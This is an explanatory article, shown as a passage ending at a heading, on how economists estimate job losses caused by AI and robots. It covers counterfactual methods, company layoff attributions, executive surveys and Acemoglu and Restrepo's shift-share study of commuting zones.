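# Attributing Job Displacement to AI Adoption in Firms and Local Labor Markets

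## What does it mean to say that AI cost someone a job?

Job displacement happens when a machine or software takes over work that people used to do. *The Effects of Automation on Labor Demand* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022) starts its history of the fear of displacement in 1589, when workers threatened William Lee, the inventor of a machine for knitting stockings. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes gave the fear its modern name, "technological unemployment". Economists have since studied displacement by computers and industrial robots, and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 many turned to artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly large language models, which write text and computer code on request. Some of this research estimates how much work AI could take over. The harder task is attribution, which means determining whether employment at a given firm or in a given place changed because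 firms there began to use AI.

Suppose an insurer installs software that processes claims, and a year later it employs forty fewer clerks. The software eliminated forty jobs only if the insurer would otherwise have employed the same number of clerks as before. If it was selling fewer policies and would have cut fifteen clerks anyway, the software eliminated twenty-five jobs. If business was good and it would have hired ten more, the software eliminated fifty. Economists call the employment that the firm would have had without the technology the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so any figure for jobs lost to AI is the difference between an estimate of the counterfactual and the firm's actual employment.

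Sometimes the cause of job losses is so clear that a careful estimate hardly matters. When the Covid-19 pandemic struck, unemployment jumped so sharply within weeks that little else could explain it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in a March 2026 study that AI's effects may look more like those of the internet or trade with China, which were gradual and easy to confuse with the business cycle.

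### A job, a firm, a place, an economy

People attribute job losses to AI at four levels. A claim about a single job is that the post would still exist without AI. A claim about a firm is that its total staff would be larger without AI. The first can be true when the second is false. For example, a bank that replaces ten clerks with ten data analysts has displaced ten people's work but has the same headcount as before. A claim about a local labor market also covers effects outside the firm, such as clerks finding work nearby and a café losing their custom. A claim about the whole economy must also include jobs created in other regions because AI made something cheaper.

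The estimated job loss from industrial robots depends on whether it is measured locally or nationally. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) studied US commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. It estimated that one more robot in a zone reduced employment there by about six workers, including knock-on losses in local trades and services. The national estimate was smaller, at about 3.3 workers per robot, because a zone with many robots sells cheaper goods to everyone else and people elsewhere share in the income from the machines. The local estimate comes from comparing zones with one another, while the national one requires a model of how the zones trade.

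### Why layoffs are a poor count

Layoffs make the news, but they may be the least common form of displacement. A firm of 100 people might normally lose 15 a year to retirement and other employers, and hire 15 to replace them. If it buys software and hires only 10, it ends the year with 95 staff without dismissing anyone. Economists therefore distinguish between hiring, separations (people leaving for any reason) and headcount. In this firm, hiring fell, which reduced headcount, while separations stayed the same.

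Some of those missing hires are vacancies that a firm never fills after a worker leaves. Others are jobs that a growing firm would otherwise have created, and these don't appear in any personnel file. Displacement can also leave headcount unchanged. A paralegal whose software drafts routine letters may spend the afternoon on client calls instead. The software has displaced some of her work, but she still has a job, which may be better than before or may eventually pay less.

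The number of jobs lost because employers never hired is uncertain, but recent estimates are large. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported on a study by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which put US white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, compared with the 33.4 million it would have reached on its 2005 to 2019 growth path. The researchers attributed the shortfall of 1.5 million to people who were never hired rather than to layoffs. The estimate depends on the counterfactual that employment would have continued along its pre-pandemic path. The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

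Unemployment statistics can also miss people who were never hired. Anthropic found that since ChatGPT's release, Americans aged 22 to 25 had started jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI at an average rate 14 percent below the 2022 level, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Unemployment among young workers in those occupations stayed flat. A graduate who fails to get a first job may go back to school or stop looking, and the US household survey often has no previous occupation to record for someone who has never worked.

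### Fewer workers per unit, more units

A technology that displaces work reduces employment only if its displacement effect is larger than its productivity effect. The displacement effect is the fall in the number of workers needed per unit of output. The productivity effect is the extra work created when lower costs lead to lower prices and more sales.

A hypothetical firm has 100 staff and produces 1,000 units. New software cuts the labor needed for each unit by a fifth. If sales stay at 1,000 units, the firm now needs 80 people. If lower prices raise sales by 10 percent, it needs 88. It needs 100 if sales rise by 25 percent, and 112 if they rise by 40 percent. The software could therefore eliminate 20 jobs or create 12, depending on how much of the saving the firm passes on to customers and how much more they buy in response.

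The productivity effect also reaches beyond the firm, because cheaper production in one industry leaves buyers with money to spend elsewhere, and the firms that receive it need staff. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* adds a "reinstatement effect", in which technology creates new kinds of work for people, as the internet did. In this framework, automation always lowers labor's share of the value produced, but it can raise or lower the number of jobs. In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that automation may reduce the demand for labor even while it raises productivity. Only data on a particular technology can show whether it does.

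### Estimating what would have happened

Consider a firm that had 100 staff when it adopted an AI system and 95 two years later. Read on its own, the record suggests a loss of five. Over the same two years, though, similar firms that did not adopt went from 100 to 97. Three of the five jobs would probably have gone anyway, and the estimate becomes

(95 − 100) − (97 − 100) = −5 + 3 = −2.

The estimated effect is minus 2, not minus 5. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a group that did not get the technology from the change in a group that did. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one that looks for causes when treatment has not been assigned at random. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes a well-known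 example. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in the early 1990s, David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment in its fast-food restaurants with that just over the border in Pennsylvania, where the wage had not changed. They found no loss of jobs.

The subtraction implies that the adopter would have had 97 staff without the technology, which is its starting 100 plus the change among non-adopters. This counterfactual is valid only under the assumption of parallel trends, which means that without the technology both groups would have changed alike on average. The groups can differ in size, but researchers then have to decide whether they expect headcounts or percentages to change in parallel. If the comparison firms had gone from 200 to 194, the same 3 percent fall, subtracting the changes in headcount would give −5 + 6, a gain of one job, while subtracting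 the percentage changes would still give a loss of 2 percent.

The parallel trends assumption stands in for random assignment, but firms do not adopt AI at random. Adopters differ from other firms before they adopt, a problem called selection into adoption. If the firm bought its system because orders were rising, and would have grown to 103 jobs without it, the true effect is minus 8, and the estimate of minus 2 understates the loss by six jobs. If the firm was instead struggling and bought the system to survive, and would otherwise have shrunk to 93 jobs, then AI saved two jobs and the estimate has the wrong sign.

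The usual check is whether the two groups were moving together before anyone adopted. This is worth doing, but Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, warn that such tests often lack the statistical power to detect a divergence that matters. Similar trends before adoption make the parallel trends assumption more believable but don't establish it. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) lists it among the method's unverifiable assumptions.

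Two other assumptions matter a good deal for AI. The first is that firms do not react before the technology arrives. If a firm stops hiring in the year before its new system goes live, its headcount is already too low when the comparison begins, and the estimate misses those jobs. The second is that one firm's adoption does not affect the comparison firms. If the adopter wins customers from them, AI caused part of their fall from 100 to 97, and 97 is the wrong benchmark.

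With data on many firms over many years, researchers usually run the comparison as a regression with fixed effects. Each firm gets its own constant, which absorbs its permanent differences from other firms, such as size or location. Each year also gets a constant, which absorbs anything that affects all firms equally, such as a rise in interest rates. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains the simplest case, in which comparing a group with itself over time removes the group's constant, and comparing groups within a period removes the period's. Fixed effects don't remove changes that affect only adopters, such as the arrival of a new chief executive who buys AI and also likes to cut costs.

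Staggered adoption can also bias the estimate. When firms adopt AI in different years, the standard regression uses early adopters as part of the comparison group for later ones, even though the early adopters' staffing may still be adjusting. Roth and colleagues point out that the estimate can then have the opposite sign from the true effect at every firm. Newer estimators avoid this by comparing adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted.

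Researchers can get around selection by using an instrument, which is something that shifts adoption but affects employment only through adoption. For example, a government might hand out software vouchers by lottery to firms of 100 people. Suppose half of the winners adopt AI, compared with a fifth of the losers, and the winners end up with 0.6 fewer staff on average. Since the voucher changed the behavior of only 30 percent of firms, those firms must account for the whole difference, and they lost an average of 0.6 divided by 0.3, or two jobs, each. This estimate covers only the firms that adopted AI because of the voucher, not those that would have bought the software anyway, which may be the ones that AI changes most. The economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens worked out this limit in the 1990s.

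In practice, instruments are seldom as clean as a lottery. Acemoglu and Restrepo wanted to separate advances in robotics from reasons for buying robots that were specific to the United States. They combined the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe with each commuting zone's initial mix of industries, an approach called a shift-share design. They acknowledged that this approach would fail if a common shock had hurt those industries in both Europe and the United States and pushed them toward robots.

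### Could use AI, does use AI

All of these comparisons require researchers to know who adopted AI. Adoption means actual use, as recorded in surveys, purchases, licenses or usage logs. Such records are scarce for AI, so many studies rely on exposure, the extent to which AI could do or assist the work of an occupation, firm or place, whether or not anyone there uses it.

There is a wide gap between exposure, meaning the tasks AI could speed up, and actual use. Anthropic reported that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while the work-related use it saw on its own products covered 33 percent. The second figure understates use because it leaves out other companies' models. Law, existing software and the need for a human check also slow adoption. For example, a model could speed up authorizing drug refills at a pharmacy, but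 Anthropic had not seen its models do this. According to a 2026 review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure and low on use, so a study's choice of measure can change which workers it counts as affected.

High exposure to AI doesn't prove harm, either. Anthropic cited an earlier attempt to measure which US jobs companies could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of them as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs had healthy growth. Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. For example, employers may have overhired more for them during the pandemic, or they may suit remote work better. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes a tracker that showed rising unemployment claims among some groups of highly exposed workers, including those in San Francisco and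 in the technology sector. The tracker's creators cautioned that other economic influences could have produced the same pattern.

### Should adopting firms shrink or grow?

Economists have two competing expectations about how automation affects a firm's employment. The first is that a firm that automates needs fewer people and so employs fewer. In this view, any recovery in employment comes from elsewhere, as lower wages encourage businesses to create new tasks for people or as labor that machines cannot replace becomes scarce and valuable. The second is that automation makes a firm more productive, which lets it cut prices or improve quality and attract enough customers that it hires more people. Its rivals may lose work as a result, which economists call business stealing.

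Aghion and colleagues, studying French firms, favor the view that adopters grow, and they judge that these gains outweigh competitors' losses within the same industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for commuting zones show employment falling where robots spread. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, since they concern different countries and different levels of analysis. If an adopting firm adds ten people while competitors in the same town lose fifteen, a study of adopters will show growth, while a study of the town will show a net loss of five. If the competitors are abroad, the fifteen lost jobs will not appear in the adopter's national statistics.

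## Can companies' own reasons for layoffs be trusted?

Many firms now name AI among their reasons for cutting jobs, and the press adds these statements up into running totals. Managers know things that outside economists don't, such as which tasks the new software took over. But they can't observe what their headcount would have been without AI, and they choose their words with investors, staff and customers in mind.

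### How the layoff count works

The most quoted totals come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employers gave, such as AI. Nobody verifies the reasons, and some of the announced cuts never happen, as Human Resources Director noted in *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

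In November 2026 employers cited AI for 20,992 of 75,321 announced cuts, or 28 percent. From January through November they cited it for 142,393 cuts, about 21 percent of all announced cuts and well over double the 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Challenger's running total, which starts in May 2023 according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026), is now 214,218, two-thirds of it from 2026. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total through October was about 193,000, so even two tallies of company statements can differ by some 15,000 jobs.

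These numbers are small compared with ordinary turnover. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about layoffs that have already happened, recorded roughly 1.6 to 1.9 million layoffs and discharges a month in 2025. Challenger's count of cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1 percent of that. The comparison is rough, because the government figure includes people fired for poor performance, seasonal workers whose jobs ended, and layoffs at small firms that never issue a press release. Challenger's November total, which covers cuts made for any reason, equals about 4 percent of a normal month's layoffs. Employers usually give no public reason for the rest, and AI's share of those could be lower or higher.

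The monthly figures also change more abruptly than the use of software does. Employers cited AI for 1,265 cuts in October and for nearly seventeen times as many in November. Much of the increase probably came from Procter & Gamble, an Ohio company that said in November it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put November's cuts in consumer products at 16,807, the sector's highest month since at least 2012, and Ohio's at 15,790, against 1,380 a year earlier. If Procter & Gamble does explain the increase, a large part of the November figure consists of cuts planned over the next four years, which may not happen.

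Procter & Gamble gave AI as one reason among several, and Allstate called it a factor. The November figures for AI and for market and economic conditions add up to 61 percent of the month's cuts with no overlap, which suggests that even a cut made for several reasons is counted under only one. An employer with three reasons may then have its whole cut recorded under AI. If the insurer in the earlier example was also selling fewer policies, it could truthfully name AI, and the tally would attribute forty lost jobs to AI although the software eliminated twenty-five.

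### AI washing

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for layoffs it made for other reasons. By citing AI, a chief executive can present layoffs as progress instead of admitting to a problem such as falling sales or having hired too many people in 2021.

It is less clear whether investors reward companies for attributing layoffs to AI. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, described how he and his colleagues collected hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. On average, share prices barely moved when companies announced layoffs tied to AI, and in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. The payments company Block, whose shares jumped, was an exception.

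That finding weakens the simplest account of AI washing, in which companies attribute layoffs to AI and their stock rises, but does not rule it out. If a company's shares would have fallen had it blamed weak sales, then no reaction to the AI explanation is a good result for the company. Managers may also believe that citing AI helps the share price, whether or not it does.

Ma and colleagues also found that announcements of AI-related job cuts became more frequent as announcements of AI investment did. Ma interprets this as a deliberate strategy by managers who have spent heavily on AI and cut payroll because they need to show a quick return. Some of the pattern could also arise because companies are expected to talk about AI, which would lead more of them to mention it both when they invest and when they cut jobs.

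Some of the companies in that research cut staff before they invested, to free up money for AI. It is fair to call AI a cause of those layoffs, since the jobs might have survived without the spending plans. But they were not displacement in the sense used here, because no software had taken over the work. Colleagues absorbed it, or it went undone. Other firms cut staff because they expect AI to do the work soon, and they will have to hire again if they are wrong. Outsiders can rarely tell from a public announcement whether a layoff was one of these cases or whether a working system had made the team redundant.

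AI's share of announced cuts may also have risen for several reasons. Total cuts fell by 41 percent between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, and more than half of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92 percent. Leaving government out, AI's share still rose from about 6 percent to 21 percent, so employers are citing AI much more often. They may be displacing more people, or they may be blaming AI for cuts they would have attributed to restructuring in 2025. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-market data company Lightcast, said of the idea that AI was replacing workers en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data."

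### Reasons to say nothing

Company statements may also understate AI's part in layoffs, because some employers have good reason to keep quiet about it. Ma and colleagues analyzed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Firms whose employees felt worse about AI also tended to be less productive. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people at struggling firms may be gloomy about everything. But an employer that wants its remaining staff to take up AI tools won't be keen to tell them that the tools replaced their colleagues. It may also worry about unions, politicians, or customers who would rather deal with a person.

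The larger omission is the people companies decided not to hire. Companies don't announce these decisions, whatever their motives, so Challenger can't count them. The extent to which the overstatement and understatement offset each other is unknown, so the total is neither a ceiling nor a floor on the jobs that AI has displaced.

### Asking executives in confidence

Surveys remove some of these incentives, because executives answer privately and nobody publishes individual firms' answers. They also include firms that have not laid anyone off. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey. It put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It relied mostly on central bank panels, and most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or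 other senior managers.

The researchers asked executives how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected the number of employees in their business over the past three years. Executives chose among five answers, from an increase of more than 5 percent to a decrease of more than 5 percent. More than 90 percent reported no effect. The share was 95 percent in Germany, 89 percent in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and 81 percent in Australia. To calculate the average effect, the researchers counted large changes as 7.5 percent and small ones as 2.5 percent. The average was essentially zero overall and minus 0.09 percent in the United States.

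The same executives predicted that AI would lower employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a fall of 1.2 percent, and British executives expected 1.4 percent, up from 0.8 percent in early 2025. The four-country average leans toward Germany because the researchers weighted countries by number of responses, and slides from the Bank of England list 2,700 German firms and 1,100 American ones. The researchers also asked some of the British firms that expected a reduction how they would achieve it, and about two-thirds of it was to come from hiring fewer people. In a separate survey of about 3,000 Americans, workers instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

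A second survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), covers the United States in more detail. The researchers collected 603 responses from the panel of The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, and 145 from other financial executives. They asked how the firm's "use of AI" had affected total employment and other outcomes over the last 12 months, then asked about the next 12. The average effect on employment was essentially zero for 2025. For 2026, after weighting the sample to resemble the US economy, the researchers estimated a fall of 0.37 percent, or about 502,000 workers.

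Among companies that invested in AI, larger ones tended to expect job cuts and smaller ones modest job growth, while firms that did not invest showed no such pattern. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that this is because large firms employ more people who each perform a narrow set of tasks, and have larger wage bills to cut. AI can also replace roles without reducing a firm's headcount by the same amount. In written answers, 44 percent of the executives described roles that AI had replaced or would replace, yet these firms expected their total employment to fall by only 0.55 percent in 2026.

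The two surveys agree fairly well, since a fall of 1.2 percent over three years is about 0.4 percent a year. They are not fully independent, because the Atlanta Fed took part in both and the two papers share an author. The New York Fed's regional business surveys found similar results for past effects. Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog, reported, based on three years of these surveys, that firms were adapting to AI without eliminating vast numbers of jobs.

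The 502,000 is also about three and a half times Challenger's count of job cuts that employers publicly attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. A gap like this would be expected if most of the reduction happened without announcements. But the survey figure is a forecast of net change, and its statistical uncertainty range of 78,000 to 925,000 includes Challenger's count, so the difference is weak evidence of unannounced cuts.

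Baslandze and colleagues argue that asking executives directly separates AI's effect on employment from other influences. But executives must then estimate what employment would have been without AI, and this is the weak point of both surveys. Yotzov and colleagues offer some reassurance by showing that executives on their panels forecast their own firms' employment growth reasonably well a year ahead. In one test, firms that had expected to grow ten percentage points faster than others went on to grow nearly five points faster on average. This supports the view that executives know where their headcount is going, but it can't show that they know how much of the change is due to AI, because no later figure exists to check that against.

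The answer categories are coarse too. In the CFO survey, "little to no change" covers any change smaller than 1 percent in either direction. If every firm in the country had lost 0.8 percent of its jobs to AI, a total of more than a million jobs, every executive could have truthfully chosen that answer. The finding that nine in ten firms saw no effect is good evidence against large losses across the economy up to the end of 2025, but much weaker evidence against small ones. It also leaves out firms that have closed and firms that do not yet exist, and it does not cover what happened later in 2026, when the number of cuts that employers blamed on AI rose sharply.

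### Making employers report it

Some lawmakers want employers to state AI's role in layoffs officially, and New York was the first to act. State law requires businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in New York to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the state's labor department has asked on the notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the cuts. Employers that say yes must identify the technology, such as AI or robots. Bloomberg News reported in February 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices since the change, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked the box.

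Employers across the country publicly blamed AI for nearly 55,000 job cuts in 2025. The empty AI column in the New York filings doesn't directly contradict that figure, since the filers were a small group and may not have included the companies that blamed AI. But it is hard to reconcile with a large effect unless firms are reluctant to report AI layoffs on a government form. A company may be willing to mention AI to investors but not to certify it to a regulator, either because its claim was loose to begin with or because its lawyers see only risk in saying yes. The form does not distinguish between these explanations.

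Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The department would publish the results. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

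Reports of this kind would improve on press releases because every covered employer would answer the same question on the same schedule, including those with nothing to report. Researchers could then calculate the share of covered employers that blamed AI. The reports would also include unfilled vacancies for the first time. Researchers could link firms' answers to their payroll records to check whether firms that blamed AI had shrunk faster than similar firms that did not.

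The reports would still contain opinions about cause. Two firms with identical histories could give different answers depending on how they read a phrase like "because of AI", and a firm that feared bad publicity could attribute its cuts to restructuring. Jobs that a growing company would have created without AI are not vacancies, so they would go unreported. The reports would also omit business stealing. If a bank uses AI to cut its fees and takes customers from a smaller rival, the rival may lay people off and truthfully give lost business as the reason, while the bank reports no layoffs.

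## How did researchers measure the effect of robots on local jobs?

Comparing local labor markets can capture job losses that company statements leave out, such as workers who were never hired and jobs lost when one local firm takes business from another. Economists developed this method to study trade, immigration and industrial robots, and later researchers have repeatedly reused the version Acemoglu and Restrepo developed for robots.

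### From robot counts to exposure

Acemoglu and Restrepo counted the robots in each of 19 industries in the United States and several European countries, using data from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that surveys robot suppliers every year. A machine counts as an industrial robot if it works without an operator and its owner can reprogram it for different tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. An elevator does not count, because it serves only one purpose. Between 1993 and 2007 the US stock of robots grew by about one per thousand workers.

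About 30 percent of the robots in the counts were not assigned to an industry, so the researchers spread them across industries in the same proportions as the others. A larger problem was that no data showed where in the country the robots were, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the industries each commuting zone started with to predict how many robots it had gained.

They began by calculating how far each industry had automated, a figure they call the adjusted penetration of robots. It is the number of robots an industry added per thousand workers, minus the number it would have added simply by growing. Suppose car making had a million workers in 1990, 5,000 robots in 1993 and 17,000 robots in 2007, so it added 12 robots per thousand workers. If its output grew by 40 percent, it would have needed 2,000 more robots just to expand with its old methods, or 2 per thousand workers. Its adjusted penetration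 is 10. In symbols, for industry i,

A(i) = [M(i, 2007) − M(i, 1993)] / L(i) − g(i) × M(i, 1993) / L(i),

where M is the number of robots, L is the industry's employment in 1990 in thousands, and g is the growth of its output between 1993 and 2007. The subtraction changes little in practice, because most industries had few robots in 1993.

A commuting zone's exposure to robots is the sum, over all 19 industries, of each industry's adjusted penetration multiplied by its initial share of the zone's jobs:

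Exposure(c) = Σ s(i, c) × A(i),

where s(i, c) is the share of employment in zone c that industry i provided at the start. The name "shift-share" comes from the two ingredients. The shifts are the national changes in each industry, and the shares are the local job mix.

If only car making gained robots, at 10 per thousand workers, a town with 20 percent of its jobs in car making would have an exposure of 0.20 × 10 = 2.0 robots per thousand workers. A town with 2 percent of its jobs there would have an exposure of 0.2. The calculation assumes that car plants in both towns adopted robots at the industry's national rate, which may be wrong for any particular plant.

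Real zones differed by about as much as these towns, and some differed by far more. Pittsburgh, which ranked above about three quarters of zones, had about one more robot per thousand workers than Omaha, which ranked above about a quarter. Detroit had about nine more than West Palm Beach, Florida. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their predictions against the locations of robot integrators, the companies that install and program robots, and found more integrators in zones with higher exposure.

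### Why use European robots?

American robot purchases are a poor guide to how robots affect American jobs, because other events can affect both purchases and jobs. If unions win higher wages, car makers might buy robots and also hire fewer people. A recession in Detroit could change how many robots its factories buy and how many people they employ.

Acemoglu and Restrepo addressed this problem with the European data mentioned earlier, since a wage dispute in Detroit, for example, should have little effect on how many robots Swedish factories buy. They averaged each industry's adjusted penetration across Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern might be less relevant to American industry. They then combined the European averages with each zone's job mix in 1970, long before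 robots could have altered it.

This European measure is their instrument, and the arithmetic is the same as in the software voucher example. Across 722 commuting zones, one more robot per thousand workers in the European measure was associated with a fall of 0.45 percentage points, relative to other zones, in the share of the population in private employment between 1990 and 2007. It was also associated with 1.15 more robots per thousand workers in the measure built from US robot counts. Dividing 0.45 by 1.15 gives an estimated fall of 0.39 points for one more American robot per thousand workers. The same procedure gives a fall of 0.77 percent in hourly wages.

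These estimates allow for differences between zones in region, population, education, the importance of manufacturing, imports from China and the share of routine jobs. US robot counts by industry begin only in 2004, so the researchers made a rough estimate for the whole period by scaling up the change from 2004 to 2007. Another way of filling the gap gave almost the same result, a fall of 0.40 points.

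Town A's exposure is 1.8 higher than town B's, and 1.8 × 0.39 is about 0.7, so robots would lower A's employment-to-population ratio by about 0.7 percentage points relative to B's. If A has 100,000 residents, that is 700 jobs. With roughly 60 workers for every 100 residents, A also has about 108 more robots than it would at B's exposure. Each robot therefore accounts for six or seven lost jobs, in line with the earlier estimate of about six.

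Most of the six jobs lost per robot were outside the factories, which helps explain why the figure is higher than the roughly three people whose work one robot was assumed to do. Manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 points of the 0.45-point fall, and much of the rest came from construction, shops and personal services, as households with less income spent less locally. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had left the labor force, so local unemployment rates would not have reflected most of the job losses.

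The size of the effect also depends on the period. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the data to 2014, the fall in employment shrank to 0.25 points, while the fall in wages grew to 1.1 percent. They suggest that wages kept adjusting and that lower pay brought back some of the jobs.

### From one town to the whole country

Multiplying the local estimate by the 120,000 robots that the United States added between 1993 and 2007 gives about 756,000 lost jobs. That would be the national loss only if robots in one zone had no effect on employment in other zones.

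Cheaper goods and shared profits spread some of the gains from robots across towns. Suppose these raise the employment ratio by 0.3 points in both towns. Town A loses 2.0 × 0.39 = 0.78 points from its own exposure and gains 0.3, so robots lower its ratio by 0.48. Town B loses 0.08 and gains 0.3, so robots raise its ratio by 0.22. The gap between them is still 0.70. It would be the same if the shared gain were zero or one full point, because the comparison subtracts anything that both towns receive. More data on towns would therefore not reveal the size of the shared gain.

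If firms in some towns took business from firms in others, the shared effect would be negative and the local estimate would understate the national job loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used their model of trade between zones to estimate the national figure.

The researchers took most of the model's inputs from other research, including estimates that robots cut costs by about 30 percent. They didn't know how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages, or how easily the supply of robots and installers expands when demand rises. For these two quantities, they chose the values that made the model reproduce their local estimates of 0.39 percentage points for employment and 0.77 percent for wages. In the model, one more robot per thousand workers nationwide lowered the employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That is about 400,000 jobs, or the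 3.3 per robot given earlier.

As a check on the model, the researchers compared the 136 percent rise in robot use it implied with the actual 139 percent rise in the stock of robots. The national result changed little when they tried other plausible inputs. They still urged more caution about it than about the local estimates, because comparing towns cannot test how the model treats trade and shared profits.

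### Two ways to justify the design

The local estimate depends on the claim that robots, and not something else, made exposed zones fall behind. Economists have two separate arguments that could support this claim, known as exogenous shares and exogenous shifts. "Exogenous" means unrelated to the other forces that affect the outcome.

Treating the industry shares as exogenous requires a version of the parallel trends assumption. Without robots, zones with many car jobs in 1970 must have followed the same employment path after 1990 as zones with few, and the same must hold for the other industries. *Bartik Instruments* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift, 2020) showed that researchers who use shift-share measures, also called Bartik instruments, typically rely on this assumption. Under this assumption, the design amounts to a weighted sum of difference-in-differences comparisons, one for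 each industry.

It is hard to believe that a town's job mix affects employment only through robots, because a town with a large share of car jobs is exposed to everything that happens to car making, including new foreign competitors and changes in fuel prices. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, call such shares "generic" and conclude that they cannot plausibly justify Acemoglu and Restrepo's design. They point out that a well-known study of Chinese imports used essentially the same shares to explain local job losses. The shares alone cannot isolate both the effect of robots and the effect of imports, because the job mix would affect employment through each of them.

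The argument from exogenous shifts allows towns with different industries to differ in other ways. It requires that the industries where robots improved most were not concentrated in places that were heading for decline or growth for other reasons. If a lottery decided which industries got better robots, for example, car towns might still be unusual in many ways, but car making would have had no better chance of winning than furniture making. On average, the towns that gained robots would then be no more prone to other troubles than the rest. Acemoglu and Restrepo's own defense fits this argument better, because they treat the European pattern as a product of advances in robotics.

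A lottery balances out such differences only if it has many draws. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018) sets out the formal condition that there must be many shifts (here, changes in robot use by industry) and that no small group of them may dominate. If only a handful of industries matter, the one that gained the most robots may also have been in trouble for unrelated reasons, and studying more towns won't solve that problem.

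### The trouble with car towns

Robots fall well short of that condition. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 19 industries, and car making alone used 38 percent of the robots. The share of local jobs in car making explained 67 percent of the variation in exposure between zones. When they used Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' method to calculate each industry's contribution to the result, car making received between 50 and 90 percent of the weight, depending on the version. The study therefore largely compares car towns with other towns. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their estimates may be sensitive to anything else that affected those towns at the same time.

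Robot installations have since become more concentrated in car making. According to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), which uses European robots in the same way to study disability benefits, car making accounted for 81 percent of new US robot installations between 2004 and 2016. To account for this, the researchers controlled for changes in each zone's car employment and allowed zones with different amounts of car making in 1970 to follow different trends.

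In one of several tests of their result, Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether the exposed zones were already declining before robots spread. Between 1970 and 1990, employment and wages in the zones that would later be most exposed followed nearly the same path as in the others. This counts against a long decline in car towns as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a new problem that arrived in the 1990s along with the robots.

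The researchers then dropped the ten most exposed zones, seven of them in Michigan. The estimated fall in employment, measured with the European figures, grew from 0.45 to 0.57 points, so Detroit and its neighbors alone did not account for the result.

The researchers' best check was to split exposure into robots in car making and robots in every other industry. If unrelated trouble in car towns had caused the whole effect, robots in plastics or metal products should have shown little or none. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 0.46 points for robots in car making and 0.37 points for robots elsewhere. The second estimate is less precise, with a plausible range from about 0.14 to 0.60, but it doesn't depend on the fortunes of car makers.

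Chinese imports were the most obvious rival explanation for the job losses, since they also hit factory towns after 1990. The manufacturing industries that added the most robots tended to face smaller increases in Chinese imports, and controlling for those imports barely changed the estimate of robots' effect. Controlling for Mexican imports, offshoring, and exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea made little difference either.

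Textiles, paper and printing lost many jobs to imports and digital media but adopted few robots, so they lowered employment in zones with little exposure to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for these industries separately. Without that control, the estimated employment effect is about 30 percent smaller, though still negative.

### Fewer independent towns than there seem to be

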